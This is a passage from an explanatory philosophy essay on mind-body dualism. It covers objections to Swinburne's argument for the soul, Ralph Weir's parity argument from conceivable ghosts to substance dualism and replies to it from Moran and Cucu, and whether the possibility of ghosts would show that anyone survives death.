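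The main objection is that premise 2 already assumes what Swinburne wants to prove. "Whatever else is true of me" covers the possibility that I am wholly physical. If I am, I can't exist tomorrow without any of my matter, so premise 2 is false. Nobody has a reason to accept it unless she already believes that she isn't wholly physical. Kripke's point about identity strengthens the objection, because if I am my body, it is impossible for me to outlive it, however easily I can imagine doing so. Antoine Arnauld made a similar objection to Descartes in 1641. He pointed out that someone may clearly understand that a triangle is right-angled and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem, even though the theorem is true of that triangle.

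Swinburne later answered that "I" is unlike "water". People used "water" competently for centuries without knowing what water is. But in his view, anyone who can use "I" competently knows what she is referring to, so she can tell what is possible for it. This is doubtful, because a child can use "I" competently without knowing whether she is a soul, a brain or a living animal, and philosophers still disagree about which they are. Knowing which thing I am talking about doesn't seem to tell me what kind of thing it is.

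### Must non-physical experience belong to a soul?

Most property dualists have tried to distance themselves from Swinburne. Lycan sums up their attitude as the belief that property dualism is tenable "but we are not crazy". Some recent philosophers argue that they can't stop at property dualism. The October 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) notes that Chalmers himself has since expressed a preference for substance dualism.

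Ralph Weir's book *The Mind-Body Problem and Metaphysics* (2023) offers property dualists a "parity argument". Following Descartes, he defines a substance as something that could exist by itself. He argues that we can conceive of a body like ours without experiences, and equally of a "ghost" with all our experiences and no body, so anyone who trusts conceivability in the first case should trust it in the second. Moran sets out the argument in steps in a review of the book.

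1. We can conceive of ghosts in the same way as zombies.
2. If so, ghosts are possible.
3. If ghosts are possible, there are non-physical substances.

A property dualist who accepts the zombie argument cannot easily reject premise 2. Moran doubts premise 3. A ghost would be a non-physical substance, but the mere possibility of a ghost does not show that any such substance exists. Weir replies that whatever is possible for a thing is also possible for its exact duplicate, so if your ghost could exist alone, anything in you exactly like it could too. But property dualists deny that you contain any such thing. They think there is just one thing, a person or a brain, which has both physical and mental properties.

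Moran argues that to answer them, Weir needs the further principle that if some properties make up a complete thing in one situation, they do so wherever they occur. That principle isn't obvious. A tune that could stand alone as a song may also occur in the middle of a symphony, and it would be odd to conclude that the symphony has a song as a separate part.

In *Property Dualism Implies Substance Dualism*, Weir (2024) notes that property dualists rarely define "property". He thinks that once they do, their reasons for believing in non-physical properties support believing in non-physical substances too. Their usual objection to souls is that a soul couldn't interact with the body, but Weir replies that non-physical properties raise the same problem. He is right about that, and it removes one of the main reasons for thinking property dualism the safer view. He allows that panpsychism offers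 a way to avoid substance dualism.

Cucu (2024) reviews Weir's book from a dualist point of view and thinks Weir concedes too much. Weir's argument requires at least one non-physical substance for each person, but doesn't show that the person is that substance. Cucu thinks that experiences must belong to a subject, as a colour must belong to a surface, and that the ghost is identical to its mental substance. Physicalists and property dualists can agree that a pain must belong to someone, but they deny that this subject has to be non-physical.

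Rickabaugh and Moreland (2023), in *The Substance of Consciousness*, defend the soul more directly. They argue that we are aware of ourselves as well as our experiences, and that this awareness explains why dualism seems true to so many people. If so, belief in a soul rests on something like perception. But physicalists can explain why dualism would seem true even if it were false. We don't notice any neurons when we are aware of ourselves, and we can easily mistake this for noticing that we aren't physical.

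Even if Weir's argument succeeded, it might not show that people have souls in the sense most people mean. Philosophers use "substance" both for something that could exist on its own and for a single thing that lasts through time. A bundle of experiences that could exist without a body would be a substance in the first sense, but it might not include a lasting self. Many Buddhists have believed in rebirth while denying that there is such a self.

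The possibility of ghosts would not show that anyone survives death either. Chalmers thinks that zombies could have existed but that the laws of our world probably rule them out. By the same reasoning, the laws of our world may rule out ghosts. Whether they do depends on how experience and brains are connected in our world, and the evidence from anaesthesia and brain damage is again relevant to that.
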